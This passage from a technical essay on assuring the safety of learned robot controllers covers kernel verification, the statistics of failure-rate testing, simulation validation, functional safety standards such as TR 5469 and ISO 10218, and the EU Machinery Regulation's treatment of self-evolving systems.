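ROS 2 relies on an operating system, whose kernel decides which program runs and which memory it may use. If the kernel fails to enforce these memory limits, a bug in a VLA could overwrite the safety monitor's memory, even if the monitor itself has been verified.

seL4 is a kernel with a proof that its code does what its specification says. The seL4 project reports no functional correctness defects in the verified code since the team finished that proof in 2009. In the same period, people found small defects in every class of the kernel's unverified code. That is some of the best evidence anywhere that formal verification prevents bugs in working software. Further proofs, now complete for 64-bit Arm processors, show that the kernel keeps programs isolated, so an attack on an unimportant program can't spread to a critical one.

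The guarantee still has gaps. Heiser (2026) points out that a proof about C code relies on the compiler, which is a huge program and probably has bugs. seL4's developers therefore also have a proof that covers the translation into machine code. Sillitoe (2026), in *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis*, lists the start-up code as unverified and verification for multicore processors as still in progress. Sillitoe warns that a verified kernel behaves as specified but not necessarily in time, so the proof wouldn't rule out the half-second delay.

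According to the seL4 release notes (2026), the correctness proof is finished on 64-bit RISC-V processors for the version of seL4 designed to run critical and less critical programs on the same computer. The equivalent proof for 64-bit Arm is under way, and work on the two proofs has already uncovered bugs. This version would suit a robot whose monitor and VLA share a computer. But ROS 2 usually runs on Linux, so engineers would have to move at least the monitor off Linux.

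### Design choices and their costs

Engineers can make a robot easier to verify by giving its parts few connections and a precise type for each one. Eight parts that all communicate with each other have 28 links to check, while eight in a chain have seven. If a type includes units, a compiler can reject a planner that sends centimetres to a controller expecting metres. However, a part may not get information it could have used. For example, a planner that receives only a list of obstacles can't distinguish a child from a bollard.

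Limits on signals make contracts simpler and stronger, as they did for FEARL's safety module. But they also rule out some useful actions, such as a brief burst of speed to avoid a forklift.

With fixed timing, engineers can use one known delay in the stopping-distance formula. But they have to reserve enough processor time for the slowest case, and much of it goes unused the rest of the time.

Giving one component sole authority over the motors may be the most valuable of these choices. In ROS 2, several programs can send speed commands on the same topic, so a proof about the navigation software doesn't cover a forgotten test program that also sends them. If every command has to pass through one small gate, engineers can verify the speed limit and the stopping rule there once. The robot can't move if the gate fails, so the brakes must engage automatically when the gate's signal stops. This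 is a minor drawback for a wheeled robot on a level floor. A walking robot needs its motors to stay upright, so its gate needs a backup, and engineers have to prove that the gate and the backup can never command the motors at the same time.

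## Testing, simulation and the arithmetic of failure rates

Engineers can prove that a gate never passes a forbidden command, but they need tests to estimate how often a scanner will miss a person or a humanoid will lose its balance. Simple arithmetic limits what a given number of tests can show about these rates.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a robot fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. By convention, engineers rule out any value of p that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest value they can't rule out is the 95% upper bound:

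p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than a few dozen runs, this is very close to 3/n.

| Runs without a failure | Failure probability could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 12 (the humanoid's protective stops) | 22% |
| 18 (FEARL's runs with its shield on) | 15% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

To show that the probability of failure is below 1%, engineers need about 300 runs with no failures, or about 470 if one run fails.

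The same rule applies to hours of operation if failures occur at a constant rate. To show that a robot fails less than once in a million hours, engineers need about 3 million hours of operation without a failure. One robot running continuously would take about 342 years to accumulate those hours, so a fleet of 342 would need a year.

Engineers can calculate much lower failure rates for protective stops from the lifetimes of their parts. They can't do this for software, because its failures come from design mistakes rather than wear.

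### The classic arguments about very low rates

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

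A larger fleet of 10,000 cars could cover the 275 million miles in about six weeks, but putting that many cars on public roads would itself be deployment. Injuries are far more common than deaths, at 77 per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match that rate.

Aircraft software has to meet much stricter targets. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Its average time to failure is 10 billion hours, so even engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

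Another way to try to save time is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% with one bug removed to 0.08% with six removed. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target once 23 bugs were removed. But each remaining bug appears less often than the last, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

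Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). If someone starts with no opinion about a program's reliability and sees it run for t hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 99% chance of running for the next 10 hours without one, but only a 50% chance of doing so for the next 1,000.

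An engineer can claim more if there is good reason, independent of the tests, to trust the program. A good record with earlier products gives only limited support. If a company has used the same method on eight robots and all eight met their targets, the corresponding formula gives a 90% chance that the ninth will too. Littlewood and Strigini also doubted that proofs could provide the missing confidence, since a proof may contain mistakes or rest on a wrong model. They thought proofs might one day give nearly complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but knew of no such problem in 1993. The record of the seL4 kernel since 2009 suggests that there is now at least one.

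Testing is still useful for safety. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding class of software, while recognising that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Assumptions that make the bound too low

The formula assumes independent runs. Suppose engineers test a parcel robot 30 times in each of ten buildings and see no failures. If each run is an independent sample, the 300 runs give an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. But if failures depend mainly on the building, for example on whether it has a glass door, the engineers have only ten independent samples, and the robot could fail in up to 26% of buildings. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that shared equipment, shared operators and continuous operation can make robot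 trials dependent on each other. It suggests that when sites differ a lot, testing at more sites may be more useful than repeating the training.

The tests also have to resemble real use, because a robot that passed 300 runs in an office may still fail in a hospital. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes Strigini as saying that the driving calculation assumes neither the car nor the way people use it changes. The calculation is still useful because a claim that fails even under these ideal conditions is certainly too strong, as another message in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* points out.

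Strictly, a software update resets the count of hours without failure to zero. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it might be than the old one. A manufacturer that updates its robots every month would need about 4,100 of them running day and night to collect 3 million hours on each version.

### When one test can stand for many

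Engineers can use fewer tests than this arithmetic requires when they know enough about the controller's structure. For example, if the code for the rule "stop if the reading is below 40" makes one comparison and has no memory, tests at 39 and 40 show that the threshold is correct, and the other readings don't need testing. The parcel robot's small behaviour tree has two conditions, "battery low?" and "person near?", so four tests cover every decision it can make.

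A robot that passes a physical test under the worst conditions will often pass under easier ones. If it can stop in time with its heaviest load, at full speed and on the slipperiest permitted floor, it can normally also stop when it is light, slow and on a floor with good grip. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software seldom allows such reasoning, because a program fails on particular combinations of inputs that may not look demanding.

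A neural network that reads images has no threshold in its code that engineers could test on both sides, so they can only sample its inputs. If one input in a million causes a failure, 10,000 random tests have about a 1% chance of including such an input.

### Searching for failures in simulation

In simulation, engineers can choose which situations to test instead of waiting for them to occur. Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, generated tests in two steps for a robot that hands objects to people. They used a formal model to work out a sequence of human actions, such as signalling to the robot and then taking hold of the object. A program then filled in the details at random, including the robot's starting pose and how hard the person pulled. Automatic monitors checked each run, and another program counted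 how often each monitor had anything to check. This count matters because a requirement with no violations may never have been tested.

Importance sampling estimates a low failure rate by making rare conditions common in the test runs and then correcting the estimate for how rare they really are. Suppose a slippery floor and a person stepping out in front of the robot each occur in one run in 1,000, independently of each other.

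1. Engineers set the simulator so that each condition occurs in half the runs. Both now occur together in about 250 of 1,000 runs.
2. Suppose the robot collides in 100 of those 250 runs, and never in the other 750.
3. Each condition is now 500 times as common as in reality, so each collision counts as 1/500 × 1/500, or 0.000004 of a collision.
4. The estimated collision rate is 100 × 0.000004 / 1,000, or one in 2.5 million runs.

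The 95% margin of error is about 19% of the estimate. Ordinary random simulation would need about 280 million runs for the same precision. At the 69 seconds per test that Webster and colleagues reported, the 1,000 runs would take 19 hours, and the 280 million would take about 600 years.

However, that margin holds only if collisions never occur under other conditions. A single collision on a slippery floor with nobody stepping out would add ten times the original estimate, because such runs are much more common in reality. Engineers who make the wrong conditions common can get a figure that looks precise but is far too low.

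Adaptive stress testing searches for failures with a learning program that controls disturbances in the simulator, such as sensor noise and people's movements. The program receives a reward when the robot fails and a penalty for each unlikely disturbance, so it searches for the most likely failures. A collision that needs one stumble with a probability of 1% scores better than one that needs three sensor errors with a probability of 0.1% each. The method finds failures for engineers to fix but doesn't estimate the failure rate. If it finds none, the robot may be safe or the search may have been poor.

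### Tying simulation to the real robot

All these results depend on the simulator, which can underestimate or overestimate how well the real robot will perform. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) cites a policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 attempts in simulation and 47 of 50 on the real arm. Wan and colleagues describe the opposite error in tests that use a world model, a network that generates video of what would happen next. The video may show the robot completing a task at which the real one would fail. According to Caldas and colleagues, robot developers tend to prefer real trials for this reason. The same paper also describes recording an abnormal event in the field and replaying it in simulation.

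*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) addresses how to combine a few real trials with many simulated ones in a single confidence interval. In a simple version, engineers run 1,000 simulated scenes, and the robot succeeds in 80%. They then run 50 other scenes both in the simulator and in reality. The simulated robot succeeds in 40 of the 50 and the real one in 35. The simulator therefore overestimates the success rate by 10 percentage points, and the corrected rate is 70%.

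Combining the simulated and real trials gives a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, compared with 13 for the 50 real trials alone. The margin is smaller because the simulator and the robot often produce the same result on the same scene. If their results were unrelated, the margin would grow to about 17 points, and the engineers would get a better estimate from the real trials alone.

### How researchers test learned policies

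Most evidence about learned controllers comes from far fewer trials than in these examples. Abuelsamen surveyed 113 papers on robot hands with learned controllers. Of the 89 that used real robots, 19 did not report the number of trials. Among the 39 that reported a number for each task or condition, the median was 15 and the most common number was 10. The papers also define success differently. In one, changing the thresholds for success changed the success rate for the same runs by nearly 20 percentage points.

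Samples this small can't support most of the comparisons researchers make. Suppose an old policy succeeds in 10 of 20 trials and a new one in 14 of 20. If the two were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about a third of the time. The new policy would need 17 successes for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. *Physical AI* also warns that a difference between 60% and 70% success over 20 trials may be noise.

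Some recent papers report their uncertainty properly. *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) ran 30 trials per task and gave a 95% interval for each result. On a gear-assembly task, its method succeeded 25 times (66% to 93%) and the best alternative 11 times (22% to 55%), a difference unlikely to be due to chance. *SHAPE* (2026) used 20 trials per task and added significance tests. For comparison, LEAP's 13 successes in 15 attempts give an interval of about 62% to 96%.

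Researchers can also save trials by stopping as soon as the answer is clear, but this requires a sequential test. With an ordinary test, checking the result after every trial raises the probability of a false positive. Sequential tests correct for this. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) introduced one called STEP, which needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods.

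Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, developed another, which keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each pair of trials, the program multiplies the score by

1 + ξ(new − old)

where "new" and "old" are the two policies' results, from 0 for failure to 1 for success, and ξ sets the size of the bet. With ξ = 0.5, a pair in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies the score by 1.5, and a pair in which only the old one succeeds halves it. The researchers declare the new policy better if the score reaches 20. Eight wins without a loss are enough, since 1.5^8 is 25.6. If the new policy is in fact no better, the score doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The real method adjusts ξ as results come in.

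Snyder and colleagues applied such tests to an earlier study that compared two policies on five real tasks, with 50 trials of each policy per task. When they counted only success and failure, three of the five comparisons were still undecided after all 50 trials. When they gave partial credit for completed steps, only one was still undecided, and the total number of trials fell from 376 to 286. If 50 trials often can't show which of two policies is better, many rankings based on 10 or 15 trials are probably unreliable.

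Partial credit is more useful for comparing ability than for supporting safety claims, because a robot that carries a pan of hot oil most of the way and then drops it would score well. Tests that give partial credit still need independent trials under stable conditions.

### One handover task, checked three ways

Webster and colleagues used model checking, simulation and experiments on the same task and compared the results, an approach they call corroborative verification and validation. Their robot, BERT 2, has a humanoid upper body. It picks up an object, holds it out to a person, and lets go if its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the object, has a hand on it and is pulling. The researchers set two possible targets, a 95% success rate for a factory and 60% for a laboratory.

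At first, the model checker Prism gave a success rate of almost 100%, but only 80 of 100 simulated handovers succeeded. Most of the failures occurred because the object slipped from the robot's hand, which the formal model hadn't allowed for. The real robot dropped the object in 3 of 100 grasping trials, so the simulator produced too many slips. Ten volunteers then did ten handovers each, and 88 of the 100 succeeded. In the 12 failures, the robot lost its grip twice, failed to register the person's pull seven times, and lost track of the person's hand three times.

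After the researchers corrected the simulator's physical values and sensor errors, 87.8% of 500 new runs succeeded. They also put the measured sensor errors into the formal model, but its predicted success rate stayed near 100%. The model let the robot read its sensors repeatedly until all three agreed, whereas the measured error rates applied to whole handovers. Allowing only one reading per handover lowered the predicted rate to 90.0%, and adding grip failures and a rare software crash lowered it to 88.0%.

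The researchers had tuned the model and the simulator to match the experiments, so the close agreement between the final figures of 88.0%, 87.8% and 88.0% is not strong confirmation of the success rate. The evidence for that rate is still the 100 handovers, which give an interval of roughly 80% to 93%. This interval may be too narrow, because the volunteers' results ranged from 6 to 10 successes out of 10, but it is enough to conclude that the robot meets the laboratory target and misses the factory one.

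The disagreements were more useful than the final agreement because they exposed the slipping objects and the misinterpreted error rates. One of the 500 simulations also revealed the crash, which happened when the motion planner failed to respond and the control program had no instructions for that case. If the real robot crashes equally often, there is about an 82% chance that 100 trials would not reveal the fault.

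Webster and colleagues didn't repeat the process for their other requirements, and several results still conflict:

| Requirement | Experiments | Simulation | Formal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the person is ready, the robot hands over the object | 88 of 98 | 446 of 446 | 88.0% |
| If the person isn't ready, the robot keeps the object | Never arose | 53 of 53 | 100% |
| The robot reaches a decision in time | 93 of 93 | 499 of 500 | 100% |
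| The robot starts at restricted speed | 78 of 98 | 437 of 500 | Not modelled |
| The hand moves slower than 250 mm/s within 10 cm of the person | 90 of 90 | Never arose | Not modelled |

In the first row, the simulation's monitor counted a person as ready only when the sensors agreed, so it couldn't register a sensor error as a failure. In the third row, the formal model includes the crash, but the formula applies only after the sensors have agreed, and the crash happens earlier. In the last row, the simulated person never came within 10 centimetres of the robot's hand, although real people often did.

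## What standards and laws accept as a demonstration

A manufacturer that has proofs and test results still has to convince regulators, insurers and customers, who mostly judge the evidence against published standards. *Die EU-Maschinenverordnung* (Launer and Karrasch, 2026) explains that standards, unlike laws, are in principle voluntary. But if the European Union has recognised a standard for a particular law, authorities presume that a product built to that standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Courts also often use standards to decide whether a manufacturer was negligent.

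### Performance levels and integrity levels

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its protective systems working correctly. Engineers list the hazards and estimate how likely and how severe the harm from each would be. They first try to remove a hazard by design, for example by making the parcel robot lighter or slower. They then add safety functions, such as a protective stop, for the risks that remain, and warn users about any that are still left.

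The more risk a safety function has to reduce, the more reliable it must be. Machinery standards express this on two scales, performance levels (PL a to PL e) and safety integrity levels (SIL 1 to SIL 3):

| Performance level | Roughly equivalent integrity level | Dangerous failures must be rarer than |
|---|---|---|
| PL b | SIL 1 | one in 100,000 hours (11 years) |
| PL d | SIL 2 | one in 1 million hours (114 years) |
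| PL e | SIL 3 | one in 10 million hours (1,140 years) |

These rates cover random hardware failures, such as a worn contactor. Engineers can guard against them by adding a second channel that still stops the machine if the first fails. DGUV, the federation of German accident insurers, calls this single-fault safety.

Software fails differently. If a programmer types 4 instead of 40 in the parcel robot's stopping rule, every robot with that program will stop too late every time. A second channel running the same program would have the same error. This is a systematic failure, and removing it requires changing the design or the way people build or use the machine.

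Testing alone can't rule out such mistakes at the required rates, since demonstrating PL d would take about 3 million hours of testing without a failure. Standards therefore also set requirements for how developers build the software. IEC 61508-3, the software part of the general functional safety standard, covers written requirements, reviews, coding rules and control of changes. From safety integrity level (SIL) 2, it highly recommends tests that run every statement in the program, and from SIL 3, every branch.

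This evidence is indirect, because nobody can convert a code review into failures per hour. It is still reasonable for a short stopping rule, which reviewers can read in full, but much less informative for a neural network, whose behaviour depends on weights that no reviewer can interpret. According to DGUV, IEC 61508 and the two main machinery standards, ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061, contain no specific requirements for AI.

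### Where TR 5469 places each kind of controller

TR 5469, the technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted, tries to fill this gap. Besides listing the problems with verifying learned models, it sorts AI technology into three classes:

- Class I: engineers can develop and review it under existing functional safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards aren't enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk sufficiently.
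- Class III: no known methods are sufficient.

It then sorts uses of the technology by how they affect safety. The examples here apply its levels to the parcel robot:

| Usage level | Role of the AI technology | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and can make its decisions automatically | A network detects people and triggers the stop |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but can't make its decisions | A network reports that the scanner's lens is getting dirty |
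| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that decides automatically | An AI tool generates the stopping rule |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions | An AI tool suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but affects it indirectly | The main controller affects how often the robot has to stop |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | The main controller is fully separated from the stop |

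Existing standards are enough for Class I technology at every level, and for all three classes at level D. At the other levels, Class II technology needs additional methods, such as those for choosing test data, and no method is accepted for Class III. According to a footnote, technology at levels A1 to C may learn only during development, so a controller that keeps learning in use is acceptable only at level D.

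The rule "if any reading is below 40, command zero speed" belongs in Class I, even at level A1. An engineer chose the number 40 and can justify it with a stopping-distance calculation.

A small network with a few physical inputs, like those for ACAS Xu, fits best in Class II. Existing standards cover the code that runs it, and proofs about its outputs can supply part of the missing evidence. TR 5469 allows Class I if engineers can extract what a network has learned and validate it as ordinary engineering knowledge. An engineer could do this for the two-unit network used earlier by checking the formula it computes, |2x − 1|, but nobody can do it for a network with thousands of weights.

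A VLA belongs in Class III if it is part of a safety function, because it has no complete specification and too many parameters to analyse. TR 5469 doesn't mention VLAs, but it describes deep learning models as likely to fall into Class II or III. The only accepted option for a developer is therefore to put the VLA at level D and have a separate system stop the robot.

Level D is hard to reach even with a separate stop, because how often the stop fails depends on how often the VLA triggers it. Suppose the stop fails once in every million times it is needed. If the VLA heads for a person once an hour, the stop fails about once in a million hours. If a retrained VLA does so ten times an hour, the stop fails about once in 100,000 hours, even though the stop itself is unchanged. TR 5469 gives this kind of effect as an example of level C. To justify level D, engineers would have to show that the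 stop is reliable enough however often the VLA triggers it.

Some requirements of IEC 61508-3 apply even to a large neural network. The network depends on libraries, a compiler and machine code, and a fault in a multiplication routine is an ordinary software error. TR 5469 treats these lower layers as candidates for Class I, and its Annex A assesses how IEC 61508-3 applies to each element. The trained weights need other evidence, because a network can fail to recognise wheelchairs even when the code that runs it has no faults.

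*Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) summarises three designs from a draft of TR 5469. A conventional backup can take over, as in the simplex architecture, or a supervisor can restrict the network to a safe range of actions, as barrier filters and shields do. If neither is possible, several networks can vote. Voting is the weakest of the three because networks tend to make similar mistakes. If two detectors each miss one person in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both miss the same person once in a million. But if the second detector misses a tenth of the people the first one misses, both miss the same person once in 10,000. Egawa and Mariani therefore recommend using different teams, training data and sensors, but engineers would still have to measure how often the networks fail together.

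TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC started work on a follow-up technical specification, TS 22440, to add requirements.

### Robot classes in ISO 10218:2025

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, sets reliability levels for specific safety functions. The 2011 edition generally required PL d or SIL 2 for every robot. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, explain that the 2025 edition divides robots into two classes:

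| | Class I | Class II |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of the moving arm | at most 10 kg | Any robot that exceeds at least one Class I limit |
| Force | at most 50 newtons | |
| Speed | at most 250 mm per second | |
| Required level | PL b or SIL 1 | PL d or SIL 2 |

The new edition also replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", which makes sense because the risk depends on the tool and the task as well as the robot.

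Suppose a Class II arm relies on a camera and a neural network to detect people and slow down. If someone approaches six times an hour, a limit of one dangerous failure per million hours allows the network to miss one approach in 6 million. Showing this by testing would take about 18 million approaches without a miss. Even a Class I arm would need about 1.8 million.

The hourly rate applies only to random hardware failures. A network on very reliable hardware could satisfy the calculation and still regularly fail to detect people in dark clothing. TR 5469 refers to ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard that covers such performance limits separately. A robot manufacturer that puts a network inside a safety function needs evidence on both hardware failures and performance limits, and a certificate for the computer covers only the hardware failures. For now, it is usually better to let the network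 control the arm's work and leave the protective stop to a conventional sensor.

According to Hartmann and colleagues, the exclusions from ISO 10218 include service robots that interact with the public, medical robots and household products. The parcel robot would be outside the standard's scope in a hospital corridor.

### Third-party assessment under the EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, applies from 20 January 2027 and covers most robots sold in the EU, including ones that don't learn. Manufacturers may assess the conformity of most machines themselves, but for six categories they must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised.

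Two of those categories concern AI. One covers safety components that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and rely on machine learning to perform a safety function, and the other covers machinery with such systems built in. According to a DGUV handout, the manufacturer can submit a sample for examination, have its whole quality system assessed, or have each machine checked. For machinery with a built-in system, *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, 2026) advises notified bodies to assess only that system.

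A VLA that only drives the robot therefore doesn't need this assessment, even if it goes on learning. But the regulation does require self-evolving control systems in general to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and to let people correct the machine at all times. The software must record data about its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep the data for a year. A verified gate between the VLA and the motors could enforce the limits on movement, but defining the VLA's "task" precisely enough to check would be harder.

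The manufacturer's risk assessment must also cover planned software updates and any intended change in the robot's behaviour. Anyone who later makes an unplanned change must arrange a new assessment if the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and the robot needs significant new protective measures as a result. This gives manufacturers a reason to decide in advance how far a robot may learn. But an update that makes a detector worse might not count as such a change, so each version needs rechecking whether or not it meets the legal test.

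### Does a frozen network count as "self-evolving"?

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". Engineers and lawyers disagree about whether it includes a network that learned during development and no longer changes.

Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that it does. On its reading, the law is concerned with the unpredictability of learned systems, which remains after training stops. A frozen network can still respond to patterns nobody showed it. Launer and Karrasch take the opposite view, that a fully trained system that no longer develops isn't covered. For the parcel robot, the two readings give these answers:

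| Component | Self-evolving safety system if frozen networks don't count? | If they do? |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written stopping rule | No | No |
| Frozen network that detects people and triggers the stop | No | Yes |
| The same network, retraining itself on site | Yes | Yes |
| VLA with no safety function | No | No |

The wording favours Launer and Karrasch's reading. A network that engineers trained and then froze has not changed itself since delivery, so "self-evolving" would be an odd description of it. The preamble also refers to risks from an "intended evolution" of a product's behaviour during its life. Intertek's reading does not clearly distinguish behaviour that evolved in the past from behaviour that is still evolving. Intertek's shorter summary, *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery*, says more cautiously that frozen models may count as self-evolving.

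Intertek has a better argument based on the purpose of the law. A category of high-risk machinery can qualify for compulsory third-party assessment because suitable standards are missing or because methods of assessing its risks are uncertain, and both reasons apply to frozen networks. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since Intertek sells assessments and Launer advises machinery manufacturers.

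The dispute over the definition matters more when a manufacturer builds a frozen person detector into its own robot than when a company sells the detector separately. The regulation lists "protective devices designed to detect the presence of persons" in another category, for which manufacturers can assess their own products only if they follow recognised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Without such a standard for learned detectors, a company selling one separately would need a notified body under either reading of the definition.

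Official guidance hasn't settled the question. The notified bodies' recommendations don't define the term. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the European Commission had published four chapters of its own guide by November 2026, but the editors hadn't fully approved the draft on AI safety functions. The Commission's guide won't be legally binding in any case. Until the question is settled, a manufacturer with a frozen network in a safety function would be wise to involve a notified body.

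Changes to the EU's AI Act have added to the uncertainty. Under the original act, an AI safety component in a machine counted as high-risk if the machine or the component needed third-party assessment. The EU Council gave the amendments final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, explain that machinery no longer falls directly under the act's high-risk rules. The Commission has until August 2028 to add equivalent safeguards to the Machinery Regulation.

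Ståhl and Romani object that this leaves workers with weaker protection in the meantime. They describe a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person and keeps no record that would explain why. Manufacturers can still follow standards written for the AI Act, but they point out that a standard can't create a protection the law doesn't guarantee. The Machinery Regulation's own requirements, including one on recording decisions, still apply from January. But the recording requirement covers only self-evolving control systems, so if frozen networks don't count as self-evolving, a forklift with a frozen detector could lawfully keep no such record.

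### Aircraft and walking robots

Aviation authorities distinguish frozen from learning systems more clearly. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance from the same year covers models trained beforehand and excludes learning in service. A frozen model still needs special evidence under this approach, but assessors have one fixed version to examine. Machinery law would be easier to apply if it made the same distinction and set requirements for both kinds.

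Walking robots are difficult to fit into either the standards or the law. The Machinery Regulation requires machines to be stable enough not to fall over. It also requires power to the motors to be cut after a normal stop, which would make a humanoid collapse. The regulation allows the power to stay on when operation requires it, provided that the stopped state is monitored and maintained. An emergency stop must also not create additional risks.

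For a humanoid, keeping its balance during a stop could therefore be part of a safety function. If a neural network does the balancing, as in Figure AI's walking controller, the manufacturer faces the same dispute over frozen models. The manufacturer would also need evidence strong enough for the required performance level, and a dozen successful stops would be far too few. ISO has started work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright.

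### Safety cases

Where standards don't prescribe enough, a manufacturer can write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. TR 5469 suggests this format for bringing together the evidence about an AI system. A short safety case for the parcel robot might claim that it won't hit anyone on the ground floor of a particular office, and support the claim like this:

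| Supporting claim | Evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The scanner detects anyone in the robot's path | 3,000 trials without a miss | The true miss rate could be as high as 0.1% |
| The monitor commands a stop within 0.1 seconds | Model checking and timing analysis | Covers only this version of the software |
| The robot stops within the distance allowed | A proof and braking tests | The floor may become more slippery |
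| The building stays as the engineers assumed | Weekly checks of the floor and glass doors | Staff may skip the checks |

The table makes it easier to see where the argument is too weak. If people step in front of the robot ten times a day, a miss rate of 0.1% would mean one missed person every 100 days. The engineers need more trials, a second kind of sensor, or a speed low enough that a collision would be harmless.

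They also have to say what "acceptably safe" means. One common criterion requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. Another requires the risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. A robot that injures fewer people than the forklifts it replaces would meet the first criterion, but it would fail the second if adding a cheap sensor would halve the remaining injuries.

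Critics object that authors can write a safety case to fit the conclusion they want. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that people asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that had a safety case. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the aircraft's long service record that it was safe, and had missed serious fire hazards.

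Robotics researchers face the same temptation on a smaller scale. The researchers who tested the nuclear inspection rover judged its navigation by the average error, which was within their tolerance, but the error in the worst run was well outside it. An author who chooses between these two measures after seeing the results can report either a pass or a failure.

Engineers can reduce this risk by fixing the measure and the threshold before the tests, and by having someone outside the project look for reasons the robot is unsafe. That person also needs the authority to delay the robot's release.
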